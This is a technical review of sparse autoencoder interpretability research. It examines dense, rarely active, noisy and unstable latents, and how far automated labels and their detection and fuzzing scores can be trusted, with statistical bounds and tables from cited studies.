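On SAEs with 131,000 latents for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the penalty largely eliminated dense latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse. Plain averages of the interpretability scores showed no clear pattern, because dense latents are a tiny part of any dictionary. The team therefore also weighted each latent's score by its density, and with this weighting the new SAEs tended to score better than those with the standard penalty. The weighting reflects how often someone who inspects a sentence token by token will see each latent's label. Thirty latents with a density of 0.5 make up 0.02%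 of a dictionary this size, but an average of 15 of them are active on each token. If 50 latents are active per token in total, that is 30% of the activity.

Interpretability scores fell as density rose under both the standard penalty and the new one, although some of the densest latents in the SAEs with the new penalty were still interpretable. The explainer also saw snippets on which the latent didn't activate, so the usual prompt, which shows only activating snippets, can't be the whole reason for the fall. But the score measures how well a label written from text predicts activations on text, so an alphabet or nullspace latent would score badly however useful it was to the model.

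Smith and colleagues worried that their penalty might only split an uninterpretable dense latent into several equally uninterpretable sparser ones, since that would also reduce the loss described above. They also thought that some dense latents might represent meaningful directions that nobody had yet interpreted. In a comment on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the write-up of this work, a reader similarly argued that if dense latents are the axes of a space that the model uses all the time, breaking them up would make the SAE less faithful to the model even while its interpretability scores improved.

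Some of the evidence for such a space comes from retraining. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, one of the workshop papers that *Dense SAE Latents* grew out of, compared SAEs trained from different random starting points. The dense latents of each SAE spanned much the same space, but the individual latents differed. This suggests that the space is real, but it also makes labels for single latents less reliable. If each training run places the axes differently, a label for one axis may describe a mixture of two real signals and fit no latent in the next run. Sun and colleagues raise the same possibility for their classes, and they saw a hint of it in latents that seemed to follow both sentence and paragraph position.

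A second precursor, *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, linked dense latents to the main directions of variation in the activations. The full study found a much narrower link, in which one pair of latents reconstructs most of the top direction, but the other dense latents are only weakly related to even the top five.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows mathematically why the pairs arise. An SAE can represent a quantity $x$ that varies from token to token as a fixed offset $b$ plus whatever its latents add. The sparsity penalty in Dorrell's model grows with the distance between $x$ and $b$, and the total of $|x - b|$ is smallest when $b$ is the median of $x$. If $x$ takes values on both sides of the median, the SAE needs one latent for each side, because latents can't be negative. Neither latent can be active on more than half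 of the tokens. If $x$ is at its minimum on more than half of the tokens, the median is that minimum and a single latent is enough.

On this account, the dense quantity is in the data, and the SAE's design splits it into two latents. *AbsTopK* (2025) proposes SAEs whose latents can take negative values, so that one latent can hold two opposing concepts. Dorrell credits Sun's group with finding that the pairs disappear in such SAEs. The theory also fits the observation that dense latents in Gemma are active on at most about half of the tokens. It doesn't fit the Pythia latents active on more than 90% of tokens, though these may result from a fault in that SAE's training. Dorrell's proof covers a single quantity and an idealised SAE, and it doesn't test whether the six classes are right.

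Dense latents have also proved hard to interpret in newer work outside language models. In the protein model Boltz-1, Jedryszek and Crook first compared latents that recur across training runs with latents that don't, after matching them for density. They found no difference, because the matching left both groups with high-density latents, almost none of which were clearly interpretable. They then used sparser latents for their main experiments. The finding doesn't show whether the dense latents lack a pattern or have one that is hard to see.

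Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of many sparse signals, and they don't claim that every dense latent has a function. They have no test that identifies the mixtures. An invented theme is wrong for a mixture because there is nothing to describe, and wrong for an alphabet or position latent because the explainer described the snippets and missed the function. The label "meaningless" would be correct only for a mixture. A label such as "active on 16% of tokens; no pattern found in text snippets" would be true of both, and researchers could replace it with "affects next tokens that begin with R" if a later test showed that effect.

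## Rarely active and noisy latents

A dense latent activates on so many snippets that the explainer can learn little about it from what they share. For a rarely active latent, the explainer may instead have only two or three snippets to read, and so few snippets nearly always have something in common.

### How latents fall silent

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied an SAE with 4,096 latents that Anthropic had trained on a one-layer language model. Of these latents, 168 were dead, meaning they were active on none of 100 million examples, and another 292 were active on fewer than one in a million. They excluded both groups, 11% of the latents, from further analysis.

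For another of their SAEs, a log-scale histogram of latent densities had two humps, near $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-7}$. The researchers could interpret almost all the latents in the higher-density hump but almost none in the other, which they named the ultralow density cluster. They suspected that this cluster was an artifact of SAE training and matched nothing in the language model.

Neel Nanda's replication, which Bricken and colleagues published alongside their paper, supports this suspicion. More than half of Nanda's latents were active on less than one token in 10,000, and these latents had nearly identical encoder weights. A single input activated 95% of them. An explainer that labelled such latents one by one would repeatedly be given the same text, and its labels would agree for that reason alone.

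Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) offers a preliminary explanation for why the encoder weights of rarely active latents look alike. Some latents never learn a direction that helps the reconstruction, so training pushes their activations down whenever they are active. Most of their encoder weights shrink toward zero, except those on a few neurons whose input to the encoder is almost constant. These weights act as a negative offset that keeps the latents off. All the useless latents learn the same offset, which would make their encoder weights similar. If this is right, their activations have no pattern, and any theme in their labels is invented.

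Larger dictionaries made the problem worse. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. They also noted that only 12 million of the 34 million latents in Anthropic's SAE were alive. To reduce the number of dead latents, they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. With both changes, 7% of the latents in a 16-million-latent SAE were dead, which is still more than a million.

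According to *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), the major public training recipes all include such a loss or an equivalent, which brings the share of dead latents to about zero. Without it, 61% to 83% of latents died in standard SAEs on three layers of Qwen3-8B, an open language model. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which applies SAEs to medical search, the loss cut the dead share from 29% to 0.4%. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that constraining the SAE's weights during training cut the share from about 20% to nearly zero without an auxiliary loss.

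Some models need a different remedy, as Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, explain. They split the input to latent $i$ into two parts,

$$w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu),$$

where $w_i$ holds the latent's encoder weights, $x$ is the activation vector and $\mu$ is its mean over all tokens. The first part is the same for every token. If it is strongly negative, no token can activate the latent, and if it is strongly positive, every token does. A large mean therefore creates dead latents and permanently active ones before training begins. With $\gamma$ for the length of the mean divided by the typical variation between tokens, the share of latents that no token in a sample of 100,000 can activate is about $\Phi(-4.26/\gamma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is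 practically zero at $\gamma = 1$ and 39% at $\gamma = 15$, roughly the value for the protein model AlphaFold3. SAEs that keep only the strongest few latents per token lose even more. Subtracting the mean first cut the initial dead share on AlphaFold3 from 98% to under 5%. For every language model in their study, Simon and colleagues could train SAEs with no dead latents at all.

Even when few latents are dead, the rest may be hard to label, since a revived latent may be active only rarely. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on synthetic data, latents counted as dead were still occasionally active.

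Papers also define "dead" differently. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has been inactive for 10 million tokens. A latent with a density of $10^{-7}$ has a 37% chance of meeting that definition in any given 10 million tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, gives an activation rate below 0.01% as a possible cut-off. But a latent just under that rate is active on nearly 1,000 of 10 million tokens, which is plenty for writing and testing a label.

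### How many examples pipelines require

The pipeline of Paulo and colleagues uses 140 activating snippets per latent for labelling and scoring, so a latent needs a density of at least 0.0014% to supply them from 10 million tokens. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) used a smaller set-up from SAEBench, a suite of tests for SAEs. They describe giving the explainer 15 activating snippets and the scorer 12, all from 2 million tokens, which requires the same minimum density.

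Other groups set lower thresholds. The one in *DLM-Scope* is equivalent to a density of 0.0003%. Evaluations usually exclude latents below the threshold, so the published averages cover only the latents that were active often enough. This matters most when the threshold excludes a large part of the dictionary, as it did for van der Ben and colleagues on Apertus-8B.

A latent can have fewer activations than the minimum because of how researchers collected them. In the large Gemma dictionaries, the share of latents that were never active fell from 15% to 5% when Paulo and colleagues used passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAEs, instead of 256. Dictionary size also affects how many latents are rarely active. In a Gemma dictionary of 16,000 latents, about 10% were active fewer than 200 times, a third of the share in the large ones. The researchers suggest that the larger dictionaries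 learned more latents specific to their training data. Some rarely active latents may therefore respond to a clear pattern that the chosen corpus seldom contains.

### What a handful of examples can show

Suppose that a label fits all $n$ of the activating snippets held back for testing. If the label really fits a share $q$ of the latent's activating snippets, the chance of this perfect result is $q^n$. Values of $q$ for which that chance is below 5% are implausible, so the 95% lower bound on $q$ is

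$$q_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Held-out snippets, all fitting | Lower bound on the true rate of fit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 50 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.97 |

A label with a perfect result on five snippets can still miss almost half of what the latent responds to, compared with about 6% for a perfect result on 50.

The bound assumes that the snippets are independent, so five copies of the same software licence count as one snippet, which lowers the bound from 0.55 to 0.05. Rarely active latents are especially prone to this problem because a few repeated documents can supply most of their examples.

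Inactive snippets are plentiful for a rare latent, and they help rule out labels that are too broad. The label "function words in narrative text" would fit thousands of snippets on which the latent is inactive, so the scorer would wrongly predict activation on them. Random inactive snippets are much less useful for choosing between "the word lighthouse" and "coastal landmarks", since few of them mention the coast.

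If the explainer reads every activating snippet, none is left to test the label, which may fit those snippets only by luck. A researcher with six snippets has to either write the label from very few of them or leave too few for an informative test.

Collecting more text solves this, but the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues needs about 140 million tokens to get enough examples for a latent with a density of one in a million, and over a billion for one from Anthropic's ultralow density cluster. Their survey of earlier work mentions an option that needs less text, which is to have a language model write new text from the label and measure whether the latent activates on it. Fifty new sentences about lighthouses would show whether lighthouses activate the latent, but not what else does.

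### Noise at every strength

More text doesn't help label a noisy latent, because its examples look unrelated however many there are. Such a latent is easy to confuse with one whose strong activations are clear but whose weak ones are messy.

Bricken and colleagues describe a latent of the second kind that responds to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent was active. When the latent was strongly active, 98% of the tokens were Arabic, and when it was barely active, 25% were. A reader who saw only the weakest examples might call the latent noisy, although even there Arabic was almost 200 times as common as in the corpus. (A later section covers an audit of weak activations by Parkhamchuk and Payne.)

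A reader has to inspect examples from each level of activation to tell the two kinds apart. Anthropic's team divided each unit's range into 11 equal bands, and an annotator who didn't know whether a unit was a latent or a neuron rated how well each band fitted one interpretation of the whole unit. The annotator rated 412 bands from 162 units. The median score, out of 14, was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the annotator couldn't form any hypothesis about the unit. For latents, the stronger bands fitted better than the weaker ones. The team suggests that a latent at a slight angle to the ideal direction would behave this way.

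An explainer could label each activation band separately, and a scorer could then test each label on the other bands. The label from the Arabic latent's strongest band should keep some predictive value in the weaker bands. For a noisy latent, the explainer would probably invent a new theme for each band, and each theme would fail on the other bands. The usual pipeline can't reveal this difference because it produces one label from a mixed sample.

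Bricken and colleagues also report that some latents that made no sense to them at first became clear when they looked more closely. There is no firm test for noise, so researchers have looked for a sign of it that doesn't depend on how closely someone examines a latent.

### Latents that appear in only one training run

One candidate is whether a latent reappears when the SAE is retrained. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on the same activations from layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the random starting weights. They took one SAE as the reference and looked for each of its latents in the other 95. A latent counted as found in another SAE if one of that SAE's latents had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. They called a latent stable if it was found in at least 95% of the other SAEs (91 or more) and unstable if it was found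 in at most 5% (four or fewer). In their comparison of SAE types, 52% of the latents in this kind of SAE were stable and 10% were unstable.

Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. But 0.18% of 2 million tokens is 3,600 activations, so most unstable latents had enough examples for a label.

The team then used the open model Qwen3-32B to both label and score the latents. Stable latents had higher detection scores, and perfect scores were about 4.5 times as common among them. Among labels that scored above 0.7, the word "substring" appeared in 39% for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. In a test with 50 labels from each group, GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart from the label alone 88% of the time.

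The figure of 4.5 may exaggerate the difference between stable and unstable latents, because each latent had only 14 scoring snippets. If the scorer were right on 95% of snippets for every stable latent and 85% for every unstable one, perfect scores would be 4.7 times as common among the stable latents ($0.95^{14}/0.85^{14}$). The scores are also plain accuracies. By the paper's description, 12 of the 14 snippets activate the latent and two are random, so a scorer that always answered "active" would usually get 0.86. A score above 0.7 is therefore no evidence that a label works. One label that scored above 0.7, for an unstable latent, described words starting with "Rum", "mist" and "of", which looks more like a list of the examples than a pattern.

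Instability may be a useful warning. When the team trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, the share of stable latents fell sharply. Detection scores could still be high, so the scores alone would not have revealed the failure. Unstable latents also matter less to the model. Because they are less active, the team removed four times as many of them as stable latents, yet this did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing the stable ones.

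An unstable latent can still have a real pattern. In the reference SAE, 1,020 unstable latents had labels that scored above 0.7. That threshold is too low to confirm all of these labels, but many are as concrete as "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words", which anyone can check against new text.

The unstable latents' directions differed from run to run, but together they filled much the same region of the activation space each time. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data built from known directions, 20 packed into a plane and 80 free to point anywhere. The trained SAEs recovered the 80 reliably, but directions in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though all 20 were real. An unstable latent may therefore be one of many possible ways to divide a real region, though the team doesn't claim that this explains every unstable latent.

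The flag would also depend on the SAE's type, size and training length, which have little to do with any single latent. At similar sparsity, 0.3% of latents were unstable in an older type of SAE and 10% in the type used for the main study. On one layer of Pythia, the unstable share was 6% with 16,384 latents and 47% with 65,536. Longer training reduced instability, but about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Few groups could train an SAE with millions of latents dozens of extra times.

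Instability is therefore a better reason to require more test snippets than to withhold a label. A sound label for an unstable latent applies only to one SAE, because someone who retrains that SAE can't expect to find the same latent.

A direction can recur across random seeds without being interpretable. The latents in the ultralow density cluster shared an encoder direction that reappeared under different seeds, but Nanda found no meaning in it. The decoder directions of the same latents looked random. These latents would therefore have counted as stable in a test that compared encoders, but probably as unstable in the test Gerasimov and colleagues used, which compares decoders.

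## How often confident labels accompany near-chance scores

Dense, rarely active and noisy latents are all prone to getting labels that new snippets don't support. Counting such labels across a whole dictionary is harder, because most published label sets record only half of the information needed.

### What has to be counted

Counting unsupported labels requires recording, for every latent, whether the explainer named a theme and how well that theme predicts the latent's activity.

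| | Score near chance | Score clearly above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer states a theme | Unsupported label | Supported label |
| Explainer abstains | Justified abstention | Missed pattern |

When the explainer abstains, the scorer has no label to test, so the score for the bottom row has to come from another label for the same latent, ideally the best one that any explainer or person can write.

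Someone looking up a label wants to know what share of confident labels have near-chance scores. Someone judging an explainer needs to know how many latents with near-chance scores received a theme when the explainer should have abstained. Most label sets can't provide that second figure because they contain no abstentions. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025), for example, GPT-4o labelled every latent that had enough examples, which was 16,299 of 16,384. Van der Ben and colleagues (2026) also left their explainers little room to abstain, asking them to describe the "concept or pattern" that the latent detects, "starting directly with the concept".

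When every latent must get a label, all the labels that score near chance are unsupported, but some of them describe real patterns badly. The share of near-chance scores is therefore an upper estimate of how often the explainer invented a theme for a latent that had none. It may be too low even for that if sampling error or flawed test items give some unsupported labels higher scores.

### What the published scores allow

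OpenAI's 2023 announcement doesn't give the share of neurons that scored near chance, but it does show that the explainer was responsible for some of the low scores. Average scores rose with more capable explainers, and also when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and revised its descriptions based on the neuron's activations on them. The neurons themselves didn't change, so the first descriptions of some low-scoring neurons must have missed a pattern. GPT-4's descriptions were still worse than those written by people.

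Paulo and colleagues published medians and quartiles, which are enough to put upper and lower bounds on the share of labels that score near chance. The cut-off in the table is a detection score of 0.58, because three quarters of randomly assigned labels score below it.

| Labels for | Median detection score | Middle half of scores | Share below 0.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.51 | 0.45–0.58 | 75% |
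| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 131,000 latents | 0.74 | 0.63–0.85 | under 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 16,000 latents | 0.70 | 0.59–0.79 | under 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SAE with 262,000 latents | 0.83 | 0.68–0.85 | under 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 32 most active neurons per token | 0.59 | 0.53–0.64 | 25–50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 most active neurons per token | 0.53 | 0.50–0.59 | 50–75% |

A slightly sharper statement is possible for the SAEs. Suppose that a share $\pi$ of the explainer's labels are no better than random ones and have the same spread of scores. Three quarters of them then fall below 0.58, so

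$$0.75\,\pi \le P(\text{score} < 0.58) < 0.25, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \pi < \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

At most a third of the labels can be worthless in this sense, and the true share could be far lower. This bound covers only latents with enough activating examples to label and score. It would be too low if invented themes tend to score slightly better than labels taken from other latents, which is conceivable because an invented theme at least fits the snippets the explainer read.

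The share of low scores also depends on the labelling procedure. When the explainer was given 10 snippets per latent instead of 40, the lower quartile dropped from 0.63 to 0.58, so about a quarter of the labels fell below the cut-off. The latents presumably had the same patterns as before, but the explainer had fewer examples of them. But a better labeller doesn't eliminate the low scores. Paulo's group had people label 100 latents, and the lower quartile was 0.64 for the human labels and 0.65 for those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. Perhaps the lowest-scoring latents have no pattern that anyone could see in the snippets, though a scorer that can't apply a correct label would produce the same result.

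Some latents with near-chance scores do have a function. Latent 157 in layer 32 of Gemma had a detection score of 0.6, and its activating snippets have no simple theme, but when active it makes the model write words associated with reputation. Paulo and colleagues tested such effects more widely with an intervention score. They amplified a latent, let the model continue a text, and measured how much the continuation helped a scorer guess a label written from the latent's effects. Latents with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this measure than latents with high ones. The correlation is weak, but it is evidence against treating a low score as a sign that a latent is meaningless.

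The intruder test avoids part of this difficulty because it needs no label. A judge only has to spot the snippet that doesn't belong with the others. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) found that a third of the latents scored above 80% and one in seven scored below 30%, which it treats as not interpretable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with those of human judges, who mostly found the same latents somewhat more interpretable than Claude did. One in seven is well below the ceiling of a third, but the two figures come from different experiments, and a latent like the one for reputation could easily fail an intruder test.

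### Real patterns with the wrong label

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) contains clear examples of misdescribed patterns. The team studied whether latents help with 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. For each task, they found the latent whose activity best separated the two groups of texts and had GPT-4o label it. Many of the labels fitted the task. For example, one latent separated texts with the phrase "living room" from others with an AUC of 0.999, and GPT-4o labelled it as references to rooms in a house, particularly living rooms and parlours. The table shows three of the labels that didn't fit.

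| What the latent picks out | AUC | GPT-4o's label |
|---|---|---|
| Items connected with Italy | 0.989 | "names of researchers and scientific authors" |
| Items connected with the United Kingdom | 0.978 | "information related to professional roles, locations, and organizations" |
| Clickbait headlines | 0.967 | "mentions of specific events, activities, or items in particular locations or settings" |

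None of the three labels is hedged. But an AUC near 1 doesn't quite prove them wrong, because each task compares two narrow groups of texts and the latent may respond to something else in the wider corpus. Another latent, which GPT-4o labelled as mathematical and programming notation, separated news articles by topic with an AUC of about 0.99. Kantamneni's team attributes that result to text length.

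Latent 105150 is a firmer case. It separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82, and its label was "statistical or numerical data and measurements". The researchers found that it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. This also explained the AUC, since the machine-written texts in that dataset ended in a full stop more often. The explainer's label doesn't match these activations, even though their pattern is unusually simple.

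Kantamneni and colleagues picked these latents because they were interesting, so the examples can't show how often confident labels score near chance. They also didn't report detection or fuzzing scores for the labels. If the latent follows Italy, the Italian label would probably do badly on detection, and it would then count as a near-chance label even though its theme wasn't invented.

### DECODE: sorting the failures by hand

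People have to look at the snippets to tell such misdescriptions from invented themes, which takes too long for thousands of latents. As a compromise, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, have experts sort a few dozen latents and use a classifier to extend their judgements to the rest. They applied this method to all 16,384 latents of an SAE for layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B.

For each latent, the experts could see 20 snippets, five from each quarter of its range of activation strengths, and three labels, one each from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They could also see each label's fuzzing, detection and embedding scores. The embedding score measures whether the label is closer in meaning to activating snippets than to other snippets.

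They could also see how far the three explainers agreed. To measure this, the researchers split each label into phrases and grouped phrases with similar meanings into clusters. If explainer $e$ wrote $p_e$ phrases, each of them gets the weight $1/p_e$, so that a wordy explainer doesn't count for more than a terse one. For a cluster $C_k$ with phrases from $|E_k|$ different explainers, and $N = 3$ explainers in all, the consensus scores for the cluster and for the whole latent are

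$$S_k = \frac{|E_k| - 1}{N - 1} \sum_{(e,j) \in C_k} \frac{1}{p_e}, \qquad S = \frac{1}{N} \sum_k S_k .$$

In a made-up example, Llama writes "missing items" and "formal documents", GPT-4o mini writes only "absence of something", and Gemini writes "things left out" and "legal language". All three explainers write about absence, so that cluster scores 1 × (½ + 1 + ½) = 2. Two write about documents, so that cluster scores ½ × (½ + ½) = 0.5. The latent's consensus is (2 + 0.5)/3 ≈ 0.83. If the three labels were unrelated, the consensus would be 0.

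If three explainers all wrote "function words in ordinary text", their consensus would be a perfect 1, however poorly that label predicted the latent. Kim and colleagues show the scores next to the consensus because explainers can share a bias.

Three experts, one with a master's degree and two doctoral students, each worked on the task for about two hours. They first compared pairs of similar latents, then judged whether the labels matched the snippets, and assigned a cause where they didn't. In each cell of the table, the first number is how many latents the expert sorted by hand, and the second is the total after automatic labelling.

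| Category | Meaning | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent Splitting | Two latents divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary | 26 / 57 | 16 / 18 | 14 / 42 |
| Well-Explained | The labels capture the pattern in the snippets | 41 / 8,403 | 40 / 7,567 | 61 / 7,319 |
| Missed Syntax | The labels omit a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix | 3 / 70 | 6 / 1,187 | 4 / 820 |
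| Missed Context | The labels omit a shared topic or tone | 2 / 731 | 3 / 243 | 2 / 590 |
| Noisy Activation | The snippets have no coherent pattern | 16 / 7,123 | 20 / 7,369 | 25 / 7,613 |
| All | | 88 / 16,384 | 85 / 16,384 | 106 / 16,384 |

Taken at face value, the totals mean that 43% to 46% of the latents have no coherent pattern, although each has three labels. Missed Syntax and Missed Context, the two categories for patterns that the explainers overlooked, cover 5% to 9%. Kim and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the SAE and that better prompts for the explainer would not fix them.

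The hand-sorted latents support a much weaker claim. The experts judged 16, 20 and 25 latents to be noisy, which is 18% to 24% of those they sorted. The classifier labeled the other 7,000 or more as noisy. Neither percentage comes from a random sample, because the system chooses typical latents first and borderline ones later. The Missed Syntax row shows the classifier's weakness, with totals of 70, 1,187 and 820 based on three, six and four examples.

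To check the results, one of the researchers independently sorted the 233 latents that at least one expert had sorted by hand, with suggestions from Claude Opus 4.8, a later Anthropic model. Agreement with this reference, measured as F1 averaged over the five categories (1 is perfect), was 0.60 to 0.65 for the experts' own judgements and 0.23 to 0.29 for the classifier's. The 233 latents are harder than average, so the classifier may do better elsewhere. But the errors seem biased in one direction. Each expert's session, with the automatic labels included, recovered 67% to 87% of the latents that the reference calls noisy and only 55% to 75% of those it calls well explained. The experts also disagreed with each other mainly about how strict to be when choosing between these two categories. If the lost well-explained latents mostly ended up as noisy, the estimate that 43% to 46% of latents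 are noisy is too high.

The similarity of the three totals is less reassuring than it looks because the experts' separate classifiers all used the same 11 measurements per latent, including the scores and the consensus. Before anyone inspects a latent in the second stage, the system also sends all latents with an average score below a threshold to the group whose labels need revision. Kim and colleagues set the default threshold at 0.35 to make the two groups roughly equal in size. The experts could change it, but if they left it near the default, the even split between well-explained and failed latents is partly a result of that setting.

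The researchers tested a rule that used only thresholds and scores, without human judgement. Under this rule, 10% of the noisy latents in the reference set were correctly identified as noisy, and 58% were classed as well explained. However, the rule used the same threshold, an average score above 0.35. A scorer that guesses earns 0.5, so a latent could pass with three worthless labels. The threshold was therefore too lenient, and the result does not show how many noisy latents scored clearly above chance.

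The "noisy" category covers both latents that have no pattern and latents whose pattern doesn't show in the 20 snippets. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that latents with several senses, and latents best described by their effect on the output, may deserve their own categories. The latent for reputation would probably have counted as noisy.

In the sessions, the first expert saw no theme in the snippets for latent 582 and borrowed one from the explainers' consensus, "careful examination of records". On a second reading, the expert found that several snippets didn't fit and rejected the labels. For latent 10361, the second expert read the consensus label, "missing", before reading the snippets. The expert found few matches and rejected the label, but later noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted it. Kim and colleagues count this reversal, and two others by the same expert, as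 a sign of anchoring. The published account doesn't establish whether the expert discovered a real pattern that takes patience to see or whether the suggested theme made loosely related phrases look like evidence.

### Whether the wording gives a label away

Unsupported labels can sound just like supported ones. Paulo and colleagues print eight labels that they didn't select for quality, all for latents active on the same short passage, and give a detection and a fuzzing score for each. Four of them, cut to their opening words, show the problem.

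| Opening of the label | Words in the full label | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns" | 9 | 0.95 and 0.88 |
| "Adjectives describing a person's expertise or proficiency" | 22 | 0.88 and 0.83 |
| "Verbs and verb-related phrases indicating necessity, ability, preparedness" | 22 | 0.63 and 0.59 |
| "Various nouns denoting sports, social groups, and objects" | 17 | 0.70 and 0.57 |

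The second and third labels have the same length and both contain the qualifier "often", which occurs in six of the eight labels, but their scores are far apart. "Various" in the last label might be a warning sign, since it suggests a list in which the explainer couldn't find a common theme. The two shortest labels are among the best and the longest is among the worst, so length and score may be linked, but eight labels are too few to establish this.

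Zhang and Wang sampled more than 28,000 latents from over 600 SAEs and grouped them by dominance, the average share of a token's total activation that a latent contributes. In their three-snippet ranking test, the scorer got the order exactly right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% of the time for the rest. To test whether the labels were too short to cover everything dominant latents respond to, the researchers requested longer labels on 28 of the SAEs, but the most dominant latents still scored lower on average. Because this test compares groups of latents, it doesn't show whether a long label deserves more or less trust than a short one.

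No published study seems to have compared judges' ratings of how confident labels sound with the labels' detection or fuzzing scores, so any percentage for "confident labels with near-chance scores" would be a guess. Confidence ratings from the explainer itself are a different measure. A study using judges' ratings might not find much, because forced labels may not vary enough in tone.

The nearest result comes from *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), which tested the descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons that OpenAI generated with GPT-4. It found that even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and that the neurons had little or no causal influence on how the model handled the concepts described. The test took each description to mean that the neuron is active on all texts that refer to the concept and on no others. A description can fail this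 strict standard badly and still predict activity better than chance, so we can't tell from the high error rates how many of the descriptions were unsupported.

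## When the score fails to expose an unsupported label

Counting near-chance scores finds unsupported labels only if those labels score near chance. Some score well above chance, many of them by luck alone.

### Luck in a hundred answers

Suppose that a scorer guesses on 50 activating and 50 inactive snippets, with equal chances of yes and no. Balanced accuracy is then the share of correct answers among 100, and its standard error is

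$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05 .$$

A scorer guessing at random on 100 yes-or-no questions gets at least 60 right 2.8% of the time. If none of the 16,384 latents in a dictionary had a pattern, about 466 labels would still score 0.60 or higher. With fewer questions per label, many more would reach that score.

| Activating and inactive snippets | Set-up | Standard error | Guesses that reach 0.60 | Among 16,384 latents |
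|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 2 | Gerasimov and colleagues | 0.19 | 28% | 4,600 |
| 50 and 20 | EleutherAI in 2024 | 0.066 | 7.1% | 1,160 |
| 50 and 50 | The example above | 0.05 | 2.8% | 466 |
| 100 and 100 | Paulo and colleagues | 0.035 | 0.28% | 47 |

Scores for random labels vary even more than scores from guessing. With 100 snippets of each kind, guessing would put a quarter of the scores above about 0.52, but a quarter of the random labels that Paulo and colleagues tested scored 0.58 or more. If those scores follow a bell curve, about one in six reached 0.60. One likely reason is that a label borrowed from another latent can happen to overlap with the right one, for example if both latents are active mostly in news reports. Testing the label on more snippets doesn't remove that advantage.

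Choosing the best of several labels by score makes the problem worse, because it also selects for luck. If the explainer writes five worthless labels for each latent and their scores are independent, the chance that at least one reaches 0.60 is 1 − 0.972⁵, or about 13%. About 2,200 latents would then have a passing label, instead of 466 with one label each. With ten labels, the chance rises to 25%. The true effect is smaller when the candidates resemble each other or share test snippets, because their scores are then correlated. Researchers can avoid the bias by scoring the chosen label again on snippets that were not used to choose it.

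Small tests are also poor at picking the better label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, scored 105 labels that Neuronpedia stores for 49 latents, most with two labels. Random halves of the same test set gave different best labels for 25% to 31% of the latents. Choosing labels at random would give different results for about half.

A stable average can hide noise in the scores of individual latents. When van der Ben and colleagues repeated the procedure with a new random draw of activating examples, lasting differences between latents accounted for only 18% of the variance in detection scores on Pythia and 7% on Apertus-8B. The ten best latents from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as expected by chance. Yet the mean detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora. Each corpus sample had only 320,000 tokens,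 so a larger sample would probably give steadier scores. Rewording a label without changing its meaning also often changed its fuzzing score.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured the noise in scores for whole SAEs. Five runs of SAEBench's labelling test on the same Gemma SAE, each with a different random seed, gave a mean score of 0.839 and a standard deviation of 0.004. A difference between two single runs is therefore reliable only if it is at least about 0.016. If each run averages 1,000 latents, the mean would be this steady even if the scores of single latents had a standard deviation of 0.13, so a reliable average doesn't show which of the SAE's labels to trust.

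Even the average labelling score could not clearly separate four SAEs that differed in one training setting. Chanin also couldn't check the score against a known truth, because the synthetic data used to check other measures contains no concepts that language could describe.

### Test items that give the answer away

Chen found that the fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia are easy to pass without the label, even though a fuzzing test is meant to require it.

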